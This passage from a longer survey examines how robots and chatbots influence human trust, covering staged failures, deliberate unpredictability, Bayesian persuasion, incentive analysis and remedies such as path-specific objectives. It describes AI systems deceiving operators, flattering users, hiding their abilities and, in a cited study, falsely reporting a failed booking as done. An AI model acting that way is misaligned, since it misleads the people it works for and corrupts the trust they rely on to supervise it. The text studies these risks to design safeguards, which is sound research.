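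A suspicious person works out when the robot would benefit from the pretence. The robot's reward is $3 - \theta$ if it pretends and $4 - 8\theta$ if it carries everything, so it does better by pretending whenever $\theta$ is above 1/7. This person can therefore conclude from a single plate only that $\theta$ is between 1/7 and 1. The table gives the person's average estimate of $\theta$ after the robot has brought one plate. The person takes over the carrying if the estimate is above 0.33.

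| What the person believed beforehand | Trusting person | Suspicious person |
|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely | 0.67, takes over | 0.57, takes over |
| Low values are much more likely | 0.43, takes over | 0.22, leaves it to the robot |

Suspicion lowers the estimate in both rows, but only enough to change what the person does in the bottom row. There the pretence no longer works, so the robot carries all four plates. In the top row, the suspicious person gets the same 2 points as the trusting one. Most of the range from 1/7 to 1 lies above 1/3, so a robot that brings one plate probably does have high costs. Suspicion therefore protects only people who already have good reason to think the robot can do more.

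### Tipping the pole

Misleading a person can sometimes help them. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal, and each tried to save effort. The robot's reward gave its own effort about five times the weight that the person gave theirs, but the person initially believed that the robot gave effort almost no weight. The planning robot first pulled the table away from the goal. The person concluded that the robot put little weight on reaching the goal and took over, and both did better overall than when the robot only ever pushed towards the goal. This strategy depends on the person learning from the robot's actions. With simulated people who never revised their opinion of the robot, the backward pull wasted effort, and the planning robot could do worse than the others.

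Losey and Sadigh then had ten volunteers, aged 18 to 29, use a keyboard to balance a pole on a moving cart while a simulated robot also pushed the cart. Each did five trials with a robot that always pushed to keep the pole upright, and five with a robot that began by tipping it. Like the person, the tipping robot was meant to keep the pole up, but it was also meant to get the person more involved. With the tipping robot, people worked the controls for significantly more of the time (p < 0.001), but the pole stayed up for significantly less of the time (p < 0.05).

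The survey answers, on a seven-point scale, show how the tipping misled people. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.05 for the tipping robot and 5.45 for the other, p = 0.38). But when asked whether the robot's goal was to keep the pole upright, they gave the tipping robot only 3.45, against 5.60 for the other (p < 0.001). They also said they had adapted more to the tipping robot. The sample was small, at ten people. The robot followed a fixed rule inspired by the theory, so the study shows that the trick works on people but doesn't test the planner itself. It also didn't include a robot that simply asked the person to do more.

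Losey and Sadigh hope to use such behaviour in rehabilitation, where patients can come to rely too much on a robot's help. A stroke patient may want to recover but still prefer to let the machine move their arm during a session. Whether the robot's goal differs from the patient's then depends on whether we consider the patient's immediate or long-term wishes.

### Keeping people guessing

People who meet the same robot repeatedly can learn to resist its influence. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) say that a robot influences someone when its behaviour changes what they do and raises the robot's own reward. They first tested a car that used a fixed model of how drivers respond. The car was rewarded for slowing the human driver, who scored points for distance covered, so their goals were nearly opposite.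 Forty-five people online and ten in a driving simulator met this car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. It slowed people at first, but by the last meetings the online participants chose to pass it significantly more often, and the drivers in the simulator got significantly further (p < 0.001 for both).

Sagheb and colleagues therefore treat the person's way of responding as a hidden state that the robot's behaviour changes, much as a trust planner treats trust. They built a simplified version of this planner for a drone, which maximises

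$$\lambda\,H(\phi') + \sum r$$

Here $r$ is the drone's ordinary reward for crossing a room quickly without hitting anyone, and $\phi'$ is the person's belief at the next step about the drone's reward. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ weights it against the ordinary reward. The drone is therefore rewarded for keeping people unsure of its goal. In practice, it switched at random between giving way only when a person was very close and giving way from further off.

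Eleven people walked back and forth to fetch blocks while a drone crossed their path. Each person met an unpredictable drone 25 times and a drone that always gave way at the same distance 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away (p < 0.001).

In a driving study, 20 people met each of three cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the full planner, one used the fixed model, and one used the fixed model with random noise in its steering and speed. By the end, only the car with the full planner still slowed people down or crossed ahead of them, and it had fewer collisions at the intersection than the other two. People found it harder to predict than the others and said they had to change their own driving more. Noise alone did not keep people responsive, perhaps because they could still tell roughly what the car was trying to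 do.

The rewards also favored the car, because a collision took 10 points from its reward and 100 from the driver's score. The driver therefore had much more reason to back down, and the planner's model of the driver accounted for this.

### Announcing the rule in advance

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, object that this reliance on unpredictability can be criticized as "strategic dishonesty". They propose that a car publish in advance how often it will nudge forward when it means to go and how often when it means to wait. Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. In their standard example, a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that reports guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It reports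 guilt 60% of the time, and half of those reports are correct, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts twice as many people as are guilty, despite knowing how the investigation works.

The robot therefore keeps much of its influence even when its rule is public. Peng and colleagues add trust to the model as the weight a driver gives the car's signal. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 30% chance that the car will go, and will drive carefully only if the chance is at least 50%. Even a perfectly clear signal raises the estimate of a driver with trust $t$ only to $0.3(1 - t) + t$, so if trust is below about 0.29, no signal can persuade the driver to be careful. The car has to know the driver's trust in advance. Peng and colleagues have tested the method only in simulation, where it eliminated collisions.

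### Influence and trust in one formula

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, put influence and trust into one cost function for a car that has to merge into another driver's lane:

$$C = \beta\,C_{\text{influence}} + (1-\beta)\,C_{\text{trust}}$$

The planner tracks how likely the other driver thinks the car is to yield, on a scale from 0 (it will push in) to 1 (it will give way). The influence cost is low when the driver is unsure but leans slightly towards expecting the car to push in. The trust cost is low when the driver is sure that the car will give way. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two costs, from 0 (trust alone) to 1 (influence alone). At every value of $\beta$, the planner rejects manoeuvres with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge.

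The formula doesn't represent the driver's trust as an attitude. The planner manages how assertive or yielding the car seems, and Mun and colleagues assume that people will trust a car whose yielding they can predict. The version they tested switched $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so it never balanced the two costs. It chose influence when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield, and otherwise it chose trust.

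In the user study, 30 people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals and met each of three cars in 20 merges. To measure trust, Mun and colleagues asked them to rate the statement "I trusted this AV to behave safely during our interactions" from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Trust only ($\beta = 0$) | Switching | Influence only ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted it to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
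| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The switching car held other drivers back about as well as the influence-only car did (p = 0.811) and better than the trust-only car did (p < 0.01). Its trust rating was also higher than the influence-only car's (p = 0.0128). The median rating was 3, below the middle of the scale, so at least half of the participants did not agree that they had trusted the car to behave safely, although Mun and colleagues describe the result as preserving trust. Participants found the switching car harder to anticipate than the trust-only car (median 4 against 6).

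In simulation, Mun and colleagues also tried a car that was predictably assertive, and it held other drivers back no better than the predictably yielding one. They conclude that influence comes from being unpredictable, but this result largely follows from how they programmed the simulated drivers, who turned cautious when unsure of the car and aggressive when sure of it. The user study did not include the assertive car, so it is unknown whether real drivers would give way to a car that pushed in every time.

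### Other drivers and operators

In these driving and drone studies, the robot only crosses the person's path. The person didn't give the robot its task and can't take over its controls. Two drivers may want the same gap, and neither has to give it up to the other. An operator can reasonably expect more, because the robot is supposed to be working for them. These results might justify some bluffing at a junction, but they don't justify bluffing an operator.

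This distinction does not appear in the mathematics. If "yields" were replaced with "does not step in", the same planner could keep an operator unsure when it was safe to step in, so that they interrupted the robot less. Whether this is a practical concern depends on how often a robot's reward differs from its operator's.

The robot's goal can differ from the person's when the robot is penalized for effort. A robot doesn't feel discomfort, so the penalty stands for something its owner wants to limit, such as battery use, wear, or time taken from other jobs. If the operator gains nothing from limiting these, the two have different goals, like the robot and the person with the plates.

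The robot and the operator may also differ on how to balance speed and safety. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) uses a search task like the one in Guo and colleagues' simulation, with an armoured robot in place of the protective gear. With the penalties in Guo and colleagues' simulation, the gear is worth wearing if the chance of a threat is above 47%. An operator who thought an injury twice as bad as the simulation assumes would want the gear whenever the chance was above 23%. At a site with a 35% chance, a robot using the simulation's penalties would advise going in without the gear, which would be wrong by the operator's values. Any trust the robot had built up at earlier sites would make the operator more likely to follow that advice.

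One remedy is for the robot to learn the person's priorities. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes two user studies in which a robot inferred these priorities from the person's behaviour and adjusted its reward to match as they worked. This raised trust and people's intention to rely on the robot only when the robot started without an informed estimate of their values. Adapting did not change the team's objective performance in either case.

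A manufacturer may also gain when its robot is used more, for example if customers pay for each hour that the robot works alone. Suppose the robot in the bottle and wine glass example succeeds with the glass 70% of the time, and its maker has added 1 point to its reward for each object it handles. An attempt on the glass is then worth −0.6 on average to the operator, but 0.4 to the robot. With a low-trust operator, a planner would clear the bottle first, because this raises the chance that the operator lets the robot handle the glass from 30% to 90%. The operator would then score 0.46 on average, compared with 1 if the robot had handed over the glass. A dropped bottle might make an operator suspicious, but this robot does an easy job well before a hard one, as an honest planner would in Case A.

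A robot that can talk can also influence trust through what it says. In the hospital delivery study, denying responsibility did the most to keep trust high, and Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that denial works by shifting the blame onto something else. Low trust served the operators better in that study, but a company that earned money from each robot delivery would gain from the denial.

### Whether a shared reward is enough

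Giving the robot exactly the operator's reward would remove these conflicts, but the robot could still have reason to hide information from the operator. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, studied teams with identical rewards in which the person doesn't know whether the robot is "capable" or "confused". In their simplest example, the pair can reach for a nearby block worth 1 point or a distant one worth 2, and a confused robot can only move towards the nearby one. If the person is only 20% sure that the robot is capable, a capable robot's best plan can be to go for the nearby block, as a confused one would. A short task doesn't leave time for the robot to show what it can do, especially if the person is slow to learn from it. In longer interactions, the best plan was more often to reveal the robot's ability.

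Thirteen people then built towers with a robot arm that either hid or revealed whether it could pick up the larger blocks. The team gained points when both chose the same block and lost points when they differed. People correctly judged the robot's ability 48% of the time when it hid it, no better than guessing, and 75% of the time when it revealed it. Yet they scored higher with the robot that hid its ability (p < 0.001), probably because it chose the same blocks whether or not it could pick up the larger ones, which made it easier to match. An online driving study with 30 people also found higher scores with robots that hid their ability. Neither study found a clear preference between the two kinds of robot.

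Operators need to know what the robot can do to calibrate their trust in it. Even a planner with the right reward may leave the operator unsure, because the knowledge isn't worth the delay on the present job. That knowledge could be very useful on the next job, but the planner will account for this only if its reward covers that job too.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove more general results about an assistant that shares a person's reward. In one example, the assistant can see which versions of a program will work on a computer and the person can't. If the assistant can't tell the person, its best action is to hide the incompatible versions from the person's list. An assistant may also have reason to disguise a person's options so that it can learn their preferences from what they choose. Both incentives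 disappear if the two can communicate freely, just as the staged failure stopped being worthwhile once the robot could hand over the glass. Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist in practice because real communication takes time and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

Communication doesn't help when the problem is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a computer command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The manual gives the exact values, while a summary gives only the right setting, which is worth 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose correctly more often when more is at stake, along the same S-shaped curve that Chen and colleagues used for operators. With the summary, the person chooses correctly 98% of the time and averages 3.93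 points. With the manual, they choose correctly 73% of the time when the right setting is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. The assistant therefore does better by withholding the manual, even though it has the same reward as the person and neither of them has a secret.

Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" rather than "deception", because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. That person knows some information is missing and can allow for it. The operators in the staged-failure simulation did not have this knowledge.

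## Whether a trust follower can also learn to manipulate

A robot that stages failures or gives bad advice does so because its designers supplied a forecast of how the operator would react. A trust follower has no such forecast, and if its rule is fixed, it will not learn to manipulate. But if designers train a follower on long-run results, it can learn which ways of changing trust improve those results, even if nobody writes down a model of trust.

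### Paths from action to reward

A causal influence diagram has one node for an agent's decision, one or more for its reward, and others for whatever else matters. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent knows when it decides.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects attendance, which affects the test results. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't influence it. The lecturer also knows what reviewers thought of their latest paper, but the reviews don't affect the test results. So the lecturer has a reason to control attendance, but not illness or the reviews.

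Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove that an agent can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable if and only if a path runs from its decision through that variable to its reward. Even with such a path, the incentive may be weak or absent in a particular case, depending on the model's numerical values. The criterion covers a single decision, so for a robot that acts many times the analyst takes one decision at a time and assumes a policy for the later ones.

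An agent has an incentive to control a variable if the expected reward of its best policy would change when only that variable behaved as if the agent had decided differently. In Case A, where a robot that never fails works with a wary operator, the planner clears the bottle first, and its expected total is 3.7 points. If the robot cleared the bottle but the operator's trust stayed as low as if the robot had dropped it, the expected total would be 1.9, so the planner has an incentive to control trust.

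*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over the variable, from intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Both require a path through the variable to the agent's reward. By these definitions, a robot with no such path through the operator's trust has no incentive to change that trust and cannot intend to.

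In the follower's diagram, an arrow runs from the operator's present trust to the robot's decision, because the robot estimates trust before it acts. Present trust also affects whether the operator steps in, and therefore how the present job turns out. The robot's action affects later trust, since the operator sees what happens. But if the robot's reward covers only the present job, the diagram has no path from later trust to the reward.

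The planner's diagram has all of these arrows, plus a few that complete a path from the robot's action, through trust, to its reward. The robot's action affects the operator's later trust, which affects whether the operator steps in on later jobs, and the planner's reward includes those jobs. The incentive to change trust therefore comes from a reward that includes later jobs, not from reading trust.

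A fixed rule does not maximise anything, so it gives the robot no incentive to manipulate trust. In Xu's TACtiC, the threshold for slowing down came from the supervisor's earlier takeovers, not from a search for the value that made later sessions go best. Xu hoped that slowing down would win trust back, but anyone reading the rule can see that aim, and the robot cannot find other ways to achieve it.

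### Followers that learn

Suppose the designers of a follower fix only one rule, that the robot reaches for the wine glass when trust is high and leaves it to the operator when trust is low. The robot learns everything else by trial and error over many tables, with an algorithm that favours whatever earns the highest total reward. The robot can choose the order of the jobs and can also drop a bottle. The table gives the expected totals under the same rewards as before.

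| What the follower does | Case A: never fails, wary operator | Case B: drops the glass 9 times in 10, trusting operator |
|---|---|---|
| Turns to the glass first, then clears the bottle | 1 | −6.02 |
| Clears the bottle, then turns to the glass | 3.7 | −6.02 |
| Drops the bottle, then turns to the glass | 0 | 0 |

In Case A the learner will settle on clearing the bottle first, as the planner did. Its incentive to build trust is larger than the planner's, 2.7 points instead of 1.8, because the follower's rule is to give up the glass completely when trust is low.

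In Case B the learner will drop the bottle. That lowers the operator's trust, which triggers the robot's rule for handing over the glass and avoids the loss of 6.02 points. The planner saved only 3.68 points with a staged failure. This robot can hand over the glass openly, but it still learns to deceive because the rule allows a handover only when trust is low. If the designers let the training adjust that rule too, the robot could learn to hand over the glass at any level of trust. It would then clear the bottle and score 1 without deception.

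The learning algorithm doesn't need a model of trust dynamics to learn manipulation. It only needs to compare total reward over runs long enough for trust to change and for that change to affect the reward.

The same point applies to Floyd and colleagues' vehicle, which adopts a behaviour for good after a run of mostly uninterrupted commands. The simulated operators had fixed preferences, so nothing the vehicle did early in a run could make them more tolerant later. A real operator might relax after a few smooth journeys and let a later fault pass. The vehicle's search would then favour behaviour that makes a good first impression, although its designers never asked for that. The vehicle could do little to influence operators this way because it chose only its speed and distance, but a robot that also chose its words could do more.

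Giving the robot more authority as trust rises creates another path from trust to mission results. Li and Zhang's robots become more likely to refuse an instruction as the operator's trust grows. Their trust-repair messages follow hand-written rules. If designers instead trained the messages on mission results, and the robot's judgement were usually better than the operator's instructions, more trust would lead to more refusals and better results. This path would exist even if trust had no effect on the operator's behaviour, because the robot's control rule ties its authority to trust.

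The optimisation may also happen outside the robot. A company might try several versions of a follower that each consider only the present job, and keep whichever did best over a month. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) simulates a similar process in content recommendation. Each recommender learned to predict which articles a user would click on, and at intervals the best recommenders replaced the worst. Users who got good recommendations came back more often, and all users grew more interested in the topics they saw. By default, the recommenders gradually encouraged users with predictable tastes to return and made those tastes more predictable.

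### No safe planning horizon

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that no planning horizon, the number of steps over which a system maximises its reward, reliably removes the incentive to influence people. Training the robot on immediate results only would therefore not reliably remove it either. They study systems that can change a person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how the person judges what the system does, including beliefs. Trust would be part of it. They count a change as influence if it differs from what would have happened had the system done nothing.

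A short horizon helps prevent manipulation in some cases. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100. The system gains nothing over two steps, but over any horizon of three or more steps it does best by converting Bob. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also prove a more general version. If a system can permanently change what someone wants, and can then earn a higher average reward than it could have earned without the change, it always does better by making the change when the horizon is long enough.

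Clickbait is a case where a longer horizon reduces manipulation. A misleading headline gets more engagement at first but makes people trust the recommendations less, so later rewards fall. A system with a one-step horizon always shows clickbait, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A staged failure takes at least two steps, one to lower the operator's trust and one to benefit, so a robot rewarded only for the present step would never learn to stage one. But if the robot speaks before the operator decides, it can influence trust and benefit from it within a single step. Suppose its maker rewards it for each object it handles, and it can tell the operator that it is good with glasses. The claim makes the operator more likely to let it try. If it then breaks the glass, the operator trusts it less,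 but that loss comes too late to affect the reward it learns from. Rewarding the robot for later steps as well would make it more careful about such claims, but would also give it a reason to drop bottles deliberately to lower the operator's trust.

### Training on people's approval

Most of the evidence on what happens when developers train a system on people's reactions comes from chatbots. Chatbots usually have no explicit estimate or forecast of trust. They resemble a trust follower that learns, because training makes them more likely to do what people have approved of.

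In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company's tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it although some expert testers had felt that something was "slightly" off.

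In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That is a sensible way to reduce behaviour people come to regret, such as clickbait, but it would do nothing about behaviour like Bob's conversion, because Bob ends up satisfied.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training on human preferences can make a model agree more often with users who are wrong. Developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to score well on it. If $p$ is the probability that the chatbot agreed with a mistaken user before this training, a small amount of training changes that probability by about

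$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ are the average rewards for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them. Nothing in the formula looks ahead. Agreement spreads if it scores better on average, and it spreads fastest when the chatbot already agrees about half the time. A chatbot that almost never agrees with a mistake has little agreement for the training to amplify.

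Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement scores better, using prompts based on an existing test, SycophancyEval, in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers rose, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had the higher average score and less common on the others.

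Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. They have not tested this. If they are right, it matters for robots, whose operators both give the orders and judge the results.

Other work suggests that people's bias toward agreeable answers is small. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In the collection with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. On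 mistaken moral claims, raters in one collection strongly favoured agreement and those in another slightly favoured correction, so the bias depends heavily on who the raters are and what developers ask them to judge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found an effect without any training on approval. They gave 14 models the same prompts with and without a short user profile. Placing the profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This is closer to the follower's familiar weakness of deferring to a person's mistakes, which seems to grow when the system knows more about that person.

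The clearest demonstration of learned manipulation uses simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through or to question whether the user really wanted to travel.

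When only 2% of users in a therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave it only to them. Everyone else got sensible advice, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not show the difference. These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.

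Williams, Carroll and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to catch. Once their reward included trust, Yu and colleagues' card-playing robots likewise moved towards tricks their teammate could not discover.

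Because the users were simulated, these results show what training finds if some people respond this way, but not how many people do. A robot that clears tables is also better protected than the booking chatbot, since a broken glass counts against it whatever the operator thinks. That protection weakens when the operator's approval is the reward, or when the robot works out of sight. A learning follower might also learn to treat some operators differently from others. Trust estimators can already sort people by how quickly they lose and regain trust, and training could find that a certain kind of reassurance works on one group.

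### Removing trust from the score

One remedy is to keep the training and planning but remove the benefit of changing trust. Farquhar and colleagues propose this for what they call delicate state, a part of the world that is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm).

There seem to be two reasons to leave the operator's trust out of the robot's reward. The first is that trust is hard to reward well. Guo and colleagues' bonus for trust, for example, can reward advice that looks right over advice that is better for the team. The second comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who note that a variable may be a measure of the agent's performance that somebody else relies on. The operator relies on trust to judge when to step in, so a robot that tries to influence that judgement interferes with its own supervision.

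Their method is to train the agent on a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state. The agent's designers choose a default action $\bar a$ and score each possible action $a$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a,\ Z_{\bar a})\,\right]$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course that the delicate state would take under the default action. Everything else follows from $a$ as usual. An ordinary planner would use $Z_a$, the course that the delicate state takes under the action itself.

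In Farquhar and colleagues' illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person standing next to a river blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it has no reason to push and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It responds to the person's position without any reason to change it, much as a trust-following robot should respond to trust.

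In the bottle and glass example, we can take the default to be that the robot does nothing and the operator's trust stays at its initial level.

| | Real expected total | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: clear the bottle, then reach for the glass | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Case A: reach for the glass, then clear the bottle | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Case B: clear the bottle, then reach for the glass | −6.02 | −6.02 |
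| Case B: drop the bottle, then reach for the glass | −2.34 | −7.02 |
| Case B: clear the bottle, then hand over the glass | 1 | 1 |

In Case A the two orders tie, because with trust held fixed each object's value doesn't depend on when the robot reaches for it. The robot no longer has a reason to build trust by doing the bottle first, although doing so would have been harmless. If it happens to start with the glass, the team loses 1.8 points. The designers could break the tie with a rule that the robot does easy jobs first. Trust would then rise as a side effect of a rule they wrote and could explain to the operator.

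In Case B the staged failure scores one point less than clearing the bottle, so the robot rejects it. The robot then clears the bottle and reaches for the glass while the operator trusts it too much. The team ends up 3.68 points worse off than if the robot had staged the failure. If the robot can hand over the glass, it chooses to do so, because handover has both the best score and the best real result.

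### What the remedy requires and what it leaves out

The designers' choice of default can bring back the behaviour they wanted to remove. Suppose the default in Case A is that the robot clears the bottle, so that trust counts as high from the second step on. Clearing the bottle first then scores 3.7 and starting with the glass scores 1.9. The robot still behaves exactly like the planner, even though it has no incentive to raise trust, because trust rises in the calculation whatever it does. A default of doing nothing is not neutral either, because an operator who watches a robot stand idle may start to doubt it. Farquhar and colleagues prefer a default taken from a policy that the designers already trust, if they can simulate it well enough. They also allow a simple forecast of how the delicate state usually changes, or its present value.

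The method also needs a causal model. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model, so watching the robot may not be enough to show that it has such an incentive. Someone must choose the model's variables and draw the arrows between them, and trust is hard to separate from related attitudes such as the operator's confidence in their own skill. Experiments alone can't reveal path-specific effects more than one step ahead. A broken glass loses the team points and changes the operator's trust, which affects later points. No experiment on real operators can break the glass for one of these effects and leave it whole for the other, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. The simplest version of the method, which holds trust at its present value, requires only an estimate of trust and a model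 of how trust affects behaviour.

The robot may still change trust by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm, even if deliberate ones could easily change it. In their recommender simulation, path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

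Trust in a robot is probably not very stable, since it responds to every success and failure the operator sees. Suppose a robot drops the glass nine times in ten, has a wary operator and must reach for both a bottle and the glass. Under the path-specific objective, both orders score −1.34, which is also the real result if the robot starts with the glass. If it starts with the bottle, the operator's trust rises, they let it try the glass, and the real result is −6.02. The tie-breaking rule that worked well in Case A would pick the bottle first, whereas a planner would start with the glass because it accounts for the effect on trust.

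Carroll, Foote and colleagues object that objectives of this kind also don't reward improving people's judgement beyond what would have happened anyway. In Case A, the robot has no reason to correct the operator's mistaken doubts. Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence when it is "unambiguously" desirable, meaning the person would be at least as well off as with an inactive system, judged by every set of preferences they might come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that no other beats.

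Suppose an operator values the objects the same way whether wary or trusting, and clears both for 0 points if the robot does nothing. In Case A, the test allows the robot to build trust with the bottle, since 3.7 is the best total available. In Case B, it rejects both the staged failure, at −2.34, and the honest attempt, at −6.02, but allows the robot to clear the bottle and hand over the glass. If the robot can't hand over the glass, the only policy that passes is to do nothing, an outcome Carroll, Foote and colleagues expect to be common. The test doesn't rule out all deception, so a robot could still mislead its operator if the team did better that way than with no robot.

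## Answering mistaken trust with information

A robot can also respond to mistaken trust by giving the operator accurate information. It compares its estimate of the operator's trust with an estimate of its own competence, and speaks if the two differ greatly. In Case B, it would say before reaching for the wine glass that it drops nine in ten. In Case A, it would say that it has never dropped one.

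Suppose the warning in Case B only makes a trusting operator wary, and the operator still lets the robot try the glass three times in ten. The expected total is then −1.34, which is 1 point better than the staged failure because the robot also clears the bottle. If the operator acts on the warning every time, the total rises to 1. In Case A, an operator who believes the robot lets it carry the glass nine times in ten, and the expected total is 3.7 in either order.

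Giving the operator information works only if the operator believes the robot and the robot's estimate of its own abilities is accurate. If the robot's software wrongly put its failure rate at 90%, the robot would talk the operator out of letting it carry the glass. But the operator could at least question a spoken claim.

Sanneman and Shah suggest that a factory robot could report that it correctly places 90% of the items it moves, or that it can lift parts of up to 10 kg but can't sense a person in its workspace. The warning about sensing shows the operator where to stop trusting the robot, which a single trust score can't do.

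This kind of robot changes what it says in response to the operator's trust but keeps the same level of autonomy, so it isn't a follower. It isn't a planner either, because it chooses messages by a fixed rule, without forecasting later trust or looking for the message with the best long-run result. Its designers expect the messages to change the operator's trust, and they build that aim into the rule.

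### A gap and a threshold

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built such a rule into a chatbot. At each step $t$, the software estimates the user's trust $H_t$ and the system's trustworthiness $M_t$, both between 0 and 1, and calculates the gap:

$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t$$

A gap above a threshold $\tau$ counts as over-trust, and a gap below $-\tau$ as under-trust. Ding and colleagues set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, because they wanted a faster response where the stakes were higher. The system responds to over-trust with a line asking the user to check the output, and to under-trust with a line saying that it performs well in general and that the user can rely on it. The gap is also meant to determine an extra prompt that makes the language model correct a flaw or explain its answer.

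About 85% of the weight in $H_t$ comes from whether the user accepted the latest answer, and the rest comes from ratings. $M_t$ started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge benchmark, and changed whenever a hidden observer recorded a fault or an improvement. The observers also planted faults. In one legal session, two planted faults lowered $M_t$ to 0.492 while $H_t$ was 0.876, a gap of 0.384. After the user rated the second faulty answer, $H_t$ fell to 0.650 and the gap to 0.158.

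Fifteen people used the chatbot for 144 steps. The warning alone left the trust estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 steps with over-trust. Corrected answers narrowed the gap on all six occasions when the user trusted the system too much, while added explanations did so on one occasion in four. But a correction narrows the gap mainly by raising $M_t$, and the software counts every correction as evidence of trustworthiness, so the gap can narrow because the chatbot improved even if the user doesn't judge it any better.

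The benchmark score also put all 15 sessions in "under-trust" before the chatbot had answered anything, because users' initial trust averaged 0.658. The rule therefore called for encouraging people to rely on the chatbot because of a general exam, which was weak evidence of how well it would do the task. The thresholds didn't work as intended either, since the strictest one, for legal tasks, triggered a response least often. Ding and colleagues conclude that the next version should compare the evidence behind the two estimates, because the gap alone doesn't show which of them is wrong.

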